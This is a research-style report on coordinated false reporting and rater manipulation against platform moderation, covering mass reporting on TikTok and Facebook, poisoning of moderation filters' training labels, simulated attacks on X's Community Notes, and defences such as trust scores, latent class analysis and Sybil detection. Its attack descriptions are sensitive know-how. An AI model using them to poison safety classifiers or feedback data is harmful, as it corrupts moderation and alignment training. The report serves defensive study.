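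Facebook declined to answer the investigators' detailed questions on the record. In a statement, it said it did not allow people to abuse its reporting tools and had invested significantly in detecting accounts that report in a coordinated or automated way.

#### Ethiopian creators on TikTok, March 2026

Adonay Berhane had 5.4 million followers on TikTok, more than any other Ethiopian creator, when he told them on 14 March 2026 that he might not post another video. TikTok had removed a large amount of his content for breaking its guidelines. He said he had only been "speaking calmly" about life, growth and healing. Sugebo (2026), in *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, reports that other Ethiopian creators describe similar sudden removals and suspensions, often during rivalries with competitors or after they challenged a popular view.

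The creators infer from this timing that rivals organised reports against them, and several believe that people can pay to have an account taken down. Sugebo, who works for the Ethiopian organisation Inform Africa, writes that the claims about paid reporting still need verification. Facts in the article also support another explanation. Moderation systems have had little training data in Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromo, so a filter could misclassify harmless videos that nobody had reported. Both explanations may be true, since false reports would send more videos to a filter that handles their language badly.

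TikTok (2026) replied on 1 April that the article offered no concrete evidence of mass-reporting services "beyond a few anecdotal opinions". The company said it reviews reported videos and acts on violations, "not the number of reports we have received". As evidence of its accuracy, it said it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide between October and December 2025.

The 5% figure is a poor measure of accuracy because many people never appeal. If TikTok removed 1,000 videos, 100 of them wrongly, and restored 40 of those on appeal, the restoration rate would be 4% but the error rate would be 10%. The figure is also a worldwide average, so the rate for videos in Amharic could be different.

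### Whether the number of reports matters

Mass reporting could work even if TikTok is right that it doesn't count reports. A second report on the same video may add nothing, but a report on a different video leads to another decision that might be wrong. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 2% of the harmless videos they check. If a group reports one of the cookery teacher's videos, it will probably stay up. If the group reports 100 of them, it can expect about two removals, and it has an 87% chance of at least one if the errors are independent.

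Some older data suggests that false reports are uncommon under ordinary conditions. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) examined Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors checked each report. The number of reports a user sent correlated strongly with the number upheld. The study concludes that a reported post was very likely to break the rules, even though nobody faced a penalty for false reporting. However, many reports could still have been false, since the two counts would have correlated perfectly even if inspectors had rejected exactly half of every user's reports. Site-wide data can also hide a campaign against a few people.

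Reports do not guarantee a removal either. The campaign group StopAntisemitism tracked 49 accounts and 324 posts to test how platforms handle reported antisemitism. TikTok acted on 48% of the posts and did better than Instagram and X, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Beats Instagram and X at Removing Reported Antisemitic Content* (2026). The group chose posts it considered antisemitic, so the result concerns violations that stayed up, not harmless posts that were removed.

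None of this evidence compares similar posts that drew different numbers of reports. A marketing professional told AlgorithmWatch that a Facebook representative had confirmed that the company could make frequently reported accounts less visible, but this claim is second-hand. Platforms could make such a comparison from their own records. They could have careful reviewers rejudge posts with similar filter scores, without seeing the report counts, and check whether wrongful removals were more common among posts with 50 reports than among those with one.

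### How a wrongful removal becomes a label

If nobody reverses a wrongful removal, the platform may store it as a correct example of a violation. Quint et al. (2026), in *Bystanders and Reporters*, note that platforms use reports to improve how they train their algorithms as well as to enforce their rules. Meta trains its technology on every reviewer's decision. The cookery teacher's video would become an example of hate speech and remain one if she gave up or lost her appeal.

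A filter's training data might include 60 posts about the Ahmadiyya movement, 50 harmless and 10 hateful. Suppose a group reports the harmless posts for religious hatred, hurried reviewers remove 20 of them, and appeals reverse two of the removals. The data would then have 28 posts labelled hateful, raising their share from 17% to 47%. A filter trained on this data is likely to give higher hate scores to new posts about the movement, including posts by people nobody has reported. If reviewers trust those scores, they will mislabel more posts, and the filter can keep making the mistake after the group stops reporting.

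This is a form of poisoning, but it is harder to screen out than a false vote because the label comes from a moderator. A platform that refuses to train on unchecked user reports would still accept that label. Requiring a moderator to confirm each report, as LinkedIn did with harassment, helps only if the moderator judges the report independently.

The evidence for this second harm is indirect. AlgorithmWatch and the Ethiopian creators described removals and suspensions, but could not see what happened to the training data. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) held workshops with 18 people, including content moderators and experts on online hate, about a phone keyboard that would warn people before they sent a toxic message. A worry that organised users could manipulate the keyboard's model came up in the workshops,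 but they did not test this. The loop follows from how platforms say they train their filters, but these sources don't show how often it happens.

Platforms can limit the effect of coordinated reports on a filter's training data in two ways. When an appeal succeeds, they can correct the stored label as well as restore the post. If a decision followed a sudden burst of reports, they can keep it out of the training data until a second reviewer who cannot see the reports has judged the post.

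### Community Notes

Community Notes, a programme on X, is meant to make the size of a group matter less. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar programmes. A bad note does less harm than a wrongful ban because the post stays up. But a group that blocks a good note can keep a correction from everyone who sees the post.

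#### The scoring model

The model at the centre of the system predicts the rating that user $u$ will give to note $n$, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful":

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

The term $\mu$ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous this rater is compared with others. The rater's and the note's positions on a single scale of opinion, which usually corresponds to political leaning, are $f_u$ and $f_n$. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side, so it accounts for ratings that come from shared views. The note's helpfulness is $i_n$. To be published, a note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 and an $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several further checks.

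Suppose 90 raters at +1 on the scale call a note helpful and 10 raters at −1 call it unhelpful. A majority vote would give it 90% support. If $\mu$ is 0.17 and all the raters are equally generous, the model can reproduce every rating exactly with $f_n=0.5$ and $i_n=0.33$, because

$$0.17+0.33+0.5=1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.17+0.33-0.5=0.$$

The note falls short of 0.40, and it would still score 0.33 with 900 supporters on the same side. If the ten opponents had found it helpful too, $f_n$ would be 0 and $i_n$ would be 0.83.

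The real model also pulls its estimates towards zero, which makes it hard for a note to succeed on a handful of ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note has $k$ ratings, and the average support left after removing generosity and shared views is $\bar r$, then

$$i_n=\bar r\cdot\frac{k}{k+8.97}.$$

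A note with an average of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. This makes coordinated support from a few accounts less effective, but it also holds back good notes. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met all the core model's other conditions and found that about a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Of the older notes in that third, 44% got no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

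#### A simulation of coordinated raters

Nobody knows for certain which notes on X are helpful or which raters are honest, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated both in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and a political position, and had 10,750 simulated raters supply about 1.84 million ratings, spread among the notes in the same uneven way as on X. They then ran X's published code on the ratings and compared its decisions with the notes' true helpfulness.

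Truong and colleagues measured four kinds of error, two of which were often high: the suppression rate, which is the share of helpful notes that the system does not publish, and the pollution rate, which is the share of published notes that are unhelpful. In a small test where every rater rated every note, the suppression rate was only 1.3%. It was far higher when each rater rated only a small share of the notes, as on X, even though every rater was honest. Truong and colleagues report a rate of 30% to 40% in the baseline condition in one part of the paper, but above 40% in every condition in another.

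The researchers then made some raters dishonest. These raters marked down helpful notes from the side they were targeting and rated all other notes normally. When they made up about 20% of all raters, the system stopped publishing helpful notes from the targeted side and treated the other side's notes much as before. The share of the targeted side's notes that it published fell from about 20% to 1%.

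A group can also raise the pollution rate by marking down helpful notes, without promoting any unhelpful ones. If the system would normally publish 80 helpful notes and 20 unhelpful ones about a subject, and the group suppresses 78 of the helpful ones, then 20 of the remaining 22 are unhelpful. The pollution rate rises from 20% to 91%.

The share of dishonest raters needed to do this depended on how the honest raters behaved. Coordinated raters had to make up 5% to 19% of all raters to reach a suppression rate of 90%, and 7% to 20% to reach a pollution rate of 90%. The system resisted best when honest raters were not polarised and rated notes from both sides equally often. Attackers needed a smaller share when raters were polarised or chose notes mainly from one side, whether their own or the other. Real conditions may be closer to the lower end of these ranges. *Hyperactive Minority Alter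 the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small minority of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings on X and is substantially more polarised than contributors as a whole.

X's code includes a filter meant to catch dishonest raters by removing anyone whose ratings match the system's final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. In one version of the simulation, where dishonest raters marked down helpful notes from both sides, the filter worked while they were few but failed once they reached about 12% of raters. By then they had changed so many decisions that their ratings looked accurate. A golden set labelled by people outside the crowd would not have shifted in this way.

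X's data contained 1,153,498 raters in June 2025, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 people. The simulation could greatly overstate the number needed to block a single note, because it spread dishonest raters at random over thousands of notes, while a real group can concentrate on one. X also has defences besides the filter that Truong and colleagues describe, which could make the real system harder to manipulate.

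#### What X changed

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers at Stanford University and X employees, describes some of those defences. X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the opinion scale. The study examined how well the core scoring model would resist manipulation without such protections. In simulations on X's data, coordinated raters could create the appearance of agreement between opposing sides. Fewer than ten extra ratings could lift up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. The calculation leaves out the honest ratings that a note attracts once people can see it, which might bring it back below the threshold.

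X responded by adding another check. Coordinated groups rely on being able to choose which notes they rate, so X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings that it has asked contributors to give. It does not publish the note if this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same influence on the sample. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the check stops notes that don't deserve publication but does not restore good notes that a group has voted down. This suppression of good notes was the main danger in the simulation by Truong and colleagues.

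X has also tried to publish notes sooner by letting a second scoring model, since late 2025, publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has assessed them. Laprevotte proposes going further and publishing a note when its ratings are stronger, on eight separate measures, than those of several notes that X has already published. The note would also have to still pass if one more rater opposed it as strongly as possible. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others, which randomly sampled raters judged about as helpful as the notes that only X had published. However, allowing for one hostile rating offers little protection against an organised group, and allowing for more would delay more notes. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) suggest giving more influence to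 raters whose past ratings have tracked quality well.

#### Meta's version

Meta asked the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, where it should introduce community notes outside the United States. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, cites the finding that 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. Meta told the Board that it monitors contributors' behaviour and had not detected coordinated manipulation. The Board could not check this, because Meta had given it only a few high-level figures in confidence. The lack of detected manipulation is also weak evidence of safety, since successful manipulation would look like real agreement.

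The Board pointed out that a note's status can change for two weeks after publication, which gives a group time to vote it down. It advised Meta to leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data showed that the safeguards worked. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta agreed to implement part of the Board's advice and to report on its criteria for expansion, but it did not commit to leaving out any particular country.

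### Safeguards against false reports

The simplest safeguard for a reporting system is to use reports only to choose what people check. A platform can treat 50 reports about one video as a single item in the queue and hide the number of reports from the reviewer. Once a careful reviewer has cleared the video, the platform need not reopen the case for further reports making the same complaint. If attackers spread their reports over many of an account's videos, one person can review all the complaints about that account together before the platform adds up the violations.

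Appeals can correct the mistakes that remain, if someone independent hears them. TikTok says users can easily appeal in the app. Everyone who told AlgorithmWatch they had been a victim of mass reporting called the appeals process illusory. Trista Hendren, a publisher of feminist books, said that the official procedures had never led to anything in eight years, and that only personal contacts at Facebook had got her posts and accounts back. The process had failed these people, so their experiences don't show how often it succeeds. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. If the second system was trained on the same decisions as the first, it may repeat the error and make the wrong label look as if two checks had confirmed it.

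#### The EU's rules on notices

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, gives people some protection that Emma did not have. Platforms must tell users why they restricted a post and offer a way to complain. They also send their reasons to a public database. One entry, the DSA Transparency Database's *Statement of reason details* (2026), records that TikTok removed a post for harassment in May 2026 "in response to a report". A creator who learns that dozens of removals in one week followed reports has better grounds to suspect a campaign than the man in Belfast had.

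Under Article 23 of the Act, a platform must warn anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices, and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It has to consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their notices these made up, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. The rule suits one person who sends false notices every day better than it suits mass reporting, where each of 500 accounts may send only one. The rule covers notices about illegal content, whereas the TikTok removal in the database followed a report under the company's own guidelines.

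When the rule was still a proposal, Kayser-Bril doubted that it would change much, since a platform would accept any report whose sender declared it was made in good faith. The Act requires platforms to publish how many suspensions they impose under Article 23. Those counts can show whether a platform uses the rule, but not how many campaigns it missed.

Article 22, by contrast, gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations with a record of expertise. A national regulator grants the status and can withdraw it from an organisation that sends too many inaccurate notices. Germany's first trusted flagger was REspect!, which lets the public report potentially illegal posts through its own website.

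Quint and colleagues surveyed 699 people who had used REspect! and compared them with 1,353 people chosen to resemble the German population. The reporters were older, better educated, more likely to be men and further to the left politically, and they gave more weight to protecting people from harm when it conflicted with free speech. Only 5% to 11% of reporters took part each month, so the survey may not represent all of them. If it does, even honest reports through a trusted flagger come from people who don't represent the wider public. Staff who check the reports can reject unfounded ones, but they cannot easily make up for posts that nobody reported.

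After public announcements about trusted flaggers, attackers also targeted the portal and the survey linked to it, and Quint and colleagues had to discard 156 inauthentic responses. They did not study whether any false reports passed from the portal to a platform. A trusted flagger has to screen carefully for false reports, because the platform would prioritize a false report from the flagger over an honest one from an ordinary user.

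## Judging feedback by who gave it

A single wrong label reveals little about the person who gave it. Somebody who marks a threat as harmless may be hostile or may have misread it. Ten labels are more informative. If an honest user gets 5% of labels wrong, the chance of three or more mistakes in ten is about 1%. A hostile user who reverses 80% of labels will almost certainly make at least three. A platform can use this difference if it can estimate which labels are wrong.

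### Limits on each contributor

The simplest measures need no such estimate. Operators can follow Bursztein's advice to limit any small group's share of the training data by capping each user's examples, or by giving each example less weight as a user sends more. Suppose a user's first report counts in full, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. One hundred reports from one user would then count about as much as five people reporting once each, and 1,000 about as much as seven or eight. With a cap of ten examples per account, the attacker who supplied 200 training examples in the test by Hillel and colleagues would have needed 20 accounts.

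Rate limits treat everyone alike, so they also discard most of the reports of an honest user who flags spam all day. They also give attackers a reason to get more accounts. Bursztein describes the industry's widespread use of rate limits as a major cause of the black markets in accounts and internet addresses.

### Comparing each user with everyone else

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how a chatbot company can train a safety filter on users' labels when some users lie about whether messages are safe. The researchers started with cross-validation, much as OpenAI did when it looked for mislabelled posts. For each part of the training data, they used a model trained on the rest to predict the labels, so they could compare every user's label with an independent prediction.

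They then tried several ways of using the disagreements. Removal by example drops every label that conflicts with its prediction. Removal by user drops every label from anyone whose labels conflict too often, which also discards the correct labels of people who lie only some of the time. Removal by user and example drops every label from the worst users, then only the conflicting labels from everyone else.

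A fourth method gives each label a trust score. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the user called message $i$ unsafe and 0 if the user called it safe, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that it is unsafe. The label's own score is the probability that the model gives to the user's answer:

$$f_i=y_ip_i+(1-y_i)(1-p_i).$$

The combined score also takes in $\bar f_{-i}$, the average score of the same user's other labels:

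$$\text{score}_i=\alpha f_i+(1-\alpha)\bar f_{-i}.$$

The program removes labels that score below a threshold. Suppose a user marks a message safe and the model gives it a 40% probability of being unsafe, so $f_i$ is 0.6. With $\alpha$ and the threshold both at 0.5, the combined score is 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, so the program keeps the label. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.40 and the program removes the label.

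#### The SafetyMix test

Ju and colleagues tested these methods on SafetyMix, a benchmark with real messages and simulated users. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. In the main test, half the users were honest and the other half reversed 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The researchers tested the resulting filters on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. They weighted the safe and unsafe groups equally, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

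The table gives the error rates for several kinds of hostile user, who made up half of all users in every column but the first:

| | All users honest | Reverse 80% of labels | Mark everything safe | Choose 80% of labels at random | Send only unsafe text, marked safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Removal by example | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
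| Removal by user | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Removal by user and example | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Combined trust score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

When users reversed their labels, removal by user and example cut the error from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% that perfect removal would achieve. It caught 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were false. In a set of 200 messages with 80 false labels, it would remove about 123 labels, 57 of them correct. The remaining 77 would include about 14 false ones, so the share of false labels would fall from 40% to 18%. A platform with millions of labels could tolerate the loss of correct labels more easily than a team building a filter for a language with few labelled posts.

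#### Hostile users who send only unsafe text

The methods failed when hostile users sent only unsafe messages, written to be hard to recognise, and marked them all safe. Removal by user and example raised the error from 21% to 28%, and none of the methods beat ordinary training. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the data had no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A model trained on this data learns that such messages are safe, so its predictions agree with the false labels. Honest users who mark a similar message unsafe may then appear to be wrong. Removal by example caught only 12% of the false labels here, and 71% of the labels it removed were correct.

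That cannot be the whole explanation, because removal by user had the highest error, 38%, even though it removed 63% of the false labels and no correct ones. Ju and colleagues do not explain this result, and chance may have played a part because the training sets were so small.

The spammers who reported their own mail to Gmail as "not spam" behaved much like these simulated users. Gmail has an advantage over SafetyMix because honest users and staff have correctly labelled a lot of similar spam. A new kind of abuse that only the abusers have labelled would be closer to the simulation.

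#### Messages to BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also used messages from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which let people object that a reply was, for example, rude or nonsensical. Crowd workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

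For the test, three crowd workers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. An existing safety filter scored the messages, and the researchers combined each score with the average for the same person's other messages. The combined scores identified bad messages better than the filter's scores alone. This supports the idea that people who misbehave tend to do so repeatedly. However, the researchers were looking for bad messages, not false labels, and did not train a new model on the cleaned data. Shuster and colleagues planned to filter later training data by user.

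### Learning each user's habits

Cross-validation works only if most labels are right. If hostile users supplied most of the labels and consistently reversed them, the models would learn the reversed rule, and the program would throw out the honest users.

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) borrows a remedy from essay marking, where several graders read the same essays so that statisticians can allow for strict and lenient graders. Several users label each message, and a program compares their labels without reading the text. It uses latent class analysis, which assumes that the messages belong to two hidden groups, A and B, and that each user has one fixed probability of labeling a message in group A "safe" and another for messages in group B. The program starts with a rough guess at the groups and uses it to estimate each user's two probabilities. It then uses those probabilities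 to reassign the messages, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

If $L_j$ is the label from user $j$, the odds that a message belongs to group A are

$$\frac{P(A\mid L)}{P(B\mid L)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\prod_j\frac{P(L_j\mid A)}{P(L_j\mid B)}.$$

Suppose 70% of messages are in group A and the rest are in group B. User 1 says "safe" about 90% of the messages in A and 10% of those in B, while users 2 and 3 do the opposite. User 1 calls a message safe, and the other two call it unsafe. Each answer is nine times as likely if the message is in A, so the odds that it is in A are $\frac{7}{3}\times9^3$, or about 1,700 to 1. If A is the safe group, users 2 and 3 are hostile, but their labels are as useful as user 1's because the program reverses them, whereas a majority vote would call the message unsafe.

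Ilagan tested this with 200 messages and 50 simulated users, five of whom labelled each message. Honest users made mistakes 5% of the time. When 90% of the users were hostile and reversed 95% of their labels, latent class analysis recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. A majority vote would then label only 2% of the messages correctly.

When the same 90% of users answered at random instead, latent class analysis became highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. A random answer is equally likely for either group, so it leaves the odds unchanged. With only five honest users among 50, about 58% of the messages would have had no label from an honest user.

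The method needs 1,000 labels for 200 messages, or five per message. It also needs at least twice as many messages as users, and it cannot include anyone who always gives the same answer, such as a hostile user who marks everything safe. This restriction makes the method hard to apply to ordinary reports, because people can report a post as a violation but have no button for "this is fine". Counting silence as "safe" would recreate the problem Gmail had with users who never click. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the method directly with the one from Ju and colleagues.

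#### Deciding which group is safe

Latent class analysis can sort messages into two groups, but it doesn't identify which group is safe. If somebody swaps the groups' names, the model fits the labels just as well, but every honest user is now classed as hostile and vice versa. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, describe the same symmetry in newer models. Their program starts from the majority vote, which leads to the correct names only if the majority is mostly right.

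Ilagan assumes the larger group is safe. This is reasonable for ordinary posts, but it could be wrong for a small batch or a queue of reported posts, where violations may outnumber harmless ones.

A few vetted labels could be enough to name each group correctly. Suppose 95% of the posts that the program put in one group are of the same kind. A moderator who checks five of them and goes by the majority will name the group correctly 99.9% of the time. If the figure is only 60%, five checks will give the right name 68% of the time, and even the right name will leave most of the sorting errors in place. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar proved a related theorem about how little trusted checking is needed when many raters are hostile.

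#### Newer versions

The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979 and is closely related to latent class analysis, estimates how often each labeller confuses one answer with another. The 2026 paper *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* tested it in a simulation with twelve labellers, two of them hostile, and three labels per item. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.2% of the correct labels, compared with 81.2% for a majority vote. When mediocre labellers replaced the hostile ones, the figures were 88.7% and 85.4%. Giving more weight to reliable labellers' votes did no better than a majority vote in either case.

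The models that Wullschleger and colleagues tested also allow for the difficulty of each item. In the simplest one, a labeller with ability $\theta_j$ correctly labels an item of difficulty $\beta_i$ with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}.$$

A labeller with an ability of 2 would be right 95% of the time on posts of difficulty −1, but only half the time on posts of difficulty 2. Because the model accounts for difficulty, it doesn't rate labellers as careless just because they happened to get hard posts.

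On film reviews, this model achieved an F1 of 0.918, compared with 0.889 for a majority vote. In another test, people identified animals in photographs, and the researchers replaced the labels of up to half of them with random answers. The model's advantage over a majority vote grew as more people's labels were replaced. But whether a joke is offensive may have no right answer, unlike an animal's species. When the researchers trained classifiers on crowd labels, they also found no method that significantly improved both F1 and calibration, which is how closely a model's scores match how often it is right. Poor calibration matters to a platform that automatically removes posts scoring above 0.99.

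Researchers are applying similar methods to chatbots. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each labeller's reliability together with the answer people really prefer, then gives more weight to the preferences it rates as reliable.

### Reputation scores for people who report

A platform can also judge people by what happened to their earlier reports. *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* (Morris, 2018) reports that Facebook was doing this by August 2018. In The Washington Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*, product manager Tessa Lyons explained that people often reported a story as false because they disagreed with it or wanted to hurt its publisher. Digital Trends' *Facebook’s ‘trustworthiness’ scores weed out fake news, false user reports* adds that users scored higher if the stories they flagged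 were false and lower if they wasted fact-checkers' time. Facebook used the scores to help prioritize stories for fact-checkers. All of this comes from Facebook's own description, which is evidence that it scored users but not that the scores worked.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) sets out a simple formula for such a score. The paper is about AI agents that report one another, but the arithmetic would be the same for people. With $v$ confirmed reports and $f$ false ones, a reporter's reputation is

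$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+f}.$$

A new reporter starts with a reputation of 0.67. Ten confirmed reports raise it to 0.92, and ten false ones lower it to 0.15. The system adds up the reputations of everyone who reports the same target and starts a check only when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 2, triggering a check takes three new reporters, or 13 who have each made ten false reports.

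An attacker can mix false reports with easy, valid ones, a tactic the paper calls reputation laundering. Someone who reports ten obvious pieces of spam and ten innocent people still has a reputation of 0.52. If each false report counted five times, it would fall to 0.19. But the attacker could then abandon the account and start again at 0.67. Giving new accounts a lower starting score would remove that incentive, but it would give little weight to a report from someone who joined yesterday and has just received a threat.

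Coppola (2020), in *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale*, proposes a filter that could learn which users' flags moderators usually uphold. Its inputs would be a post's text and the identities of the users who flagged it, and moderators' decisions would be the only labels. Coppola had built only a basic version, which counts flags to decide what moderators should review first, and reported no test results.

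The EU's trusted flaggers have a more formal kind of reputation. Platforms removed the content reported in 97% of the 29,640 notices that the French organisation Point de Contact sent in 2025, according to the EU website Better Internet for Kids. The rate may be high partly because platforms defer to an official flagger, so it isn't an independent measure of accuracy.

Platforms seldom suspend people for false reports. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The platforms suspended people 438 times for repeatedly sending unfounded notices about illegal content, compared with 1,654,304 times for unfounded complaints, a category that includes appeals against moderation decisions. YouTube accounted for about 92% of the suspensions for complaints. Suspensions for notices were so rare that either few people met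 the legal test for abuse or the platforms rarely applied it.

### Honest users who disagree

Most of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of unreliability. Suppose a labeller who speaks African American English labels 20 posts, eight of them in the dialect. She agrees with the other labellers about everything except six of the dialect posts, which they call offensive and she calls friendly. Her labels conflict with theirs 30% of the time. A platform that removes labellers above 25% would lose all 20 of her labels, including the six it most needed. The next filter would learn even less about the dialect, and labellers like her would disagree with it more often.

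In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in two datasets where earlier researchers had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people had rated potentially harmful conversations, and in the other, 207 crowd workers had answered a survey about their work. Between 15% and 19% of the participants were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked participants by three common measures of reliability and removed the lowest-ranked.

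All three measures often removed honest people with unusual opinions. On the survey, they never identified spammers more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. On the conversations, two of them helped, but worked best when they removed only 2% to 4% of the raters. Removing more than about 5% moved the average answers away from those of the honest participants.

Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. If 90% of posts are harmless, someone who always clicks "harmless" can look more reliable than an honest person who disagrees with the majority on 15% of posts. These spammers were careless or wanted quick money, so the study does not show how well the measures would catch people trying to mislead a filter. It suggests that platforms should also use other evidence, such as golden-set questions with clear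 answers or the time people spend on each task.

Scoring people by agreement can also change how they answer. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of Community Notes raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after X tied contributors' privileges to their agreement with final outcomes. The researchers argue that some raters had started to conform, though the platform's change of owner in October 2022 may also have affected who took part.

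They propose rewarding consistency instead. Their method predicts each rating from the item's quality, the rater's usual generosity and the rater's point of view, then measures how widely the rater's actual ratings vary around those predictions ($\sigma$). Each rater's weight is $1/\sigma^2$, so someone whose ratings vary half as much gets four times the weight. A person who regularly disagrees with the majority can therefore keep their influence. The method also predicted unseen ratings better than X's system. But an attacker who follows the same plan every time is also predictable, so the method may not stop disciplined manipulation.

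### Many accounts with short histories

A contributor's record is useful only if the contributor keeps the same account. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person acts through many accounts. Someone who sends one false label from each of 1,000 accounts stays under any per-account cap, and no account has enough labels to average into a trust score or to estimate the contributor's habits with latent class analysis.

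One defence is to look for accounts that behave too much alike. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this on a medical model that several participants train together. Taking the median of their contributions stopped working once fake participants formed a majority, but giving no weight to participants with identical histories kept the model almost as accurate as before, even when 60% of participants were fake. When the researchers adapted the attack to this defence, five fake participants had about a third of the total influence by the tenth round of training and all of it by the 26th.

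*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) describes a similar limit in software that selects which conflicting sources to accept. One of the four methods examined had a small margin of safety against a single fake source, but not against a group of them.

The medical study's remedy is to check participants' identities before they can contribute. A social platform could do the same for people whose labels it trains on, which would make fake accounts much more expensive. Identity checks would also exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as the atheists and LGBTQ+ advocates whom the group in Pakistan reported. A less intrusive option is to let any account report a post for review but train only on labels from accounts with a long record. Attackers would then have to build such records or buy accounts that already have them.

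## How much trusted human checking is needed

Latent class analysis needs a few checked labels to identify which of its two groups of messages is safe, and most other ways of catching hostile users also need someone who knows the right answers. Experts' time is expensive, so it matters how many answers they must supply. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, worked out how many are needed when most of the crowd may be hostile.

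### A theorem about hostile raters

Suppose $n$ people rate $n$ items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. On a platform, each item could be a labelled post, and its quality how well the label fits the rule. A trusted checker, such as an experienced moderator, can judge quality but has time for only a few items. The checker wants to find the best fraction $\beta$ of the items.

At least a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, but the checker doesn't know which ones. Reliable raters agree with the checker on average and make their mistakes independently. The others can do anything, including working together and imitating reliable ones. Each rater gets $k$ items chosen at random. The checker rates $k_0$ items after everyone else has finished, so that hostile raters can't adapt to the checker's answers.

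Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the checker has at least a 99% chance of finding $\beta n$ items whose average quality is no more than $\epsilon$ below that of the best possible selection, provided that

$$k\ge \frac{C_1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\quad\text{and}\quad k_0\ge \frac{C_2\log\left(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\right)}{\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

The theorem does not give values for the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. Neither formula contains $n$, so the checker has no more work with ten million items than with one million.

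The checker's ratings are necessary when reliable raters may be a minority. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 raters are honest and consistently prefer one half of the items. Another 400 are hostile. They shuffle the items and then rate them just as the honest group would, so they agree equally well among themselves but prefer a different half. The other 200 answer at random. No one can tell from these ratings alone which group of 400 is honest, but the checker can find out by rating 20 items. If the honest group matches the checker on 90% of items and the hostile group on 50%, the checker can expect 18 matches from the honest group and 10 from the hostile one. The hostile group has about a 0.02% chance of reaching 18.

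The algorithm looks for large groups of raters who agree, then tests each group against the checker's ratings. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, at most five separate groups can be as large as theirs. Two raters will seldom have rated the same items, so the algorithm can't find these groups simply by comparing raters in pairs.

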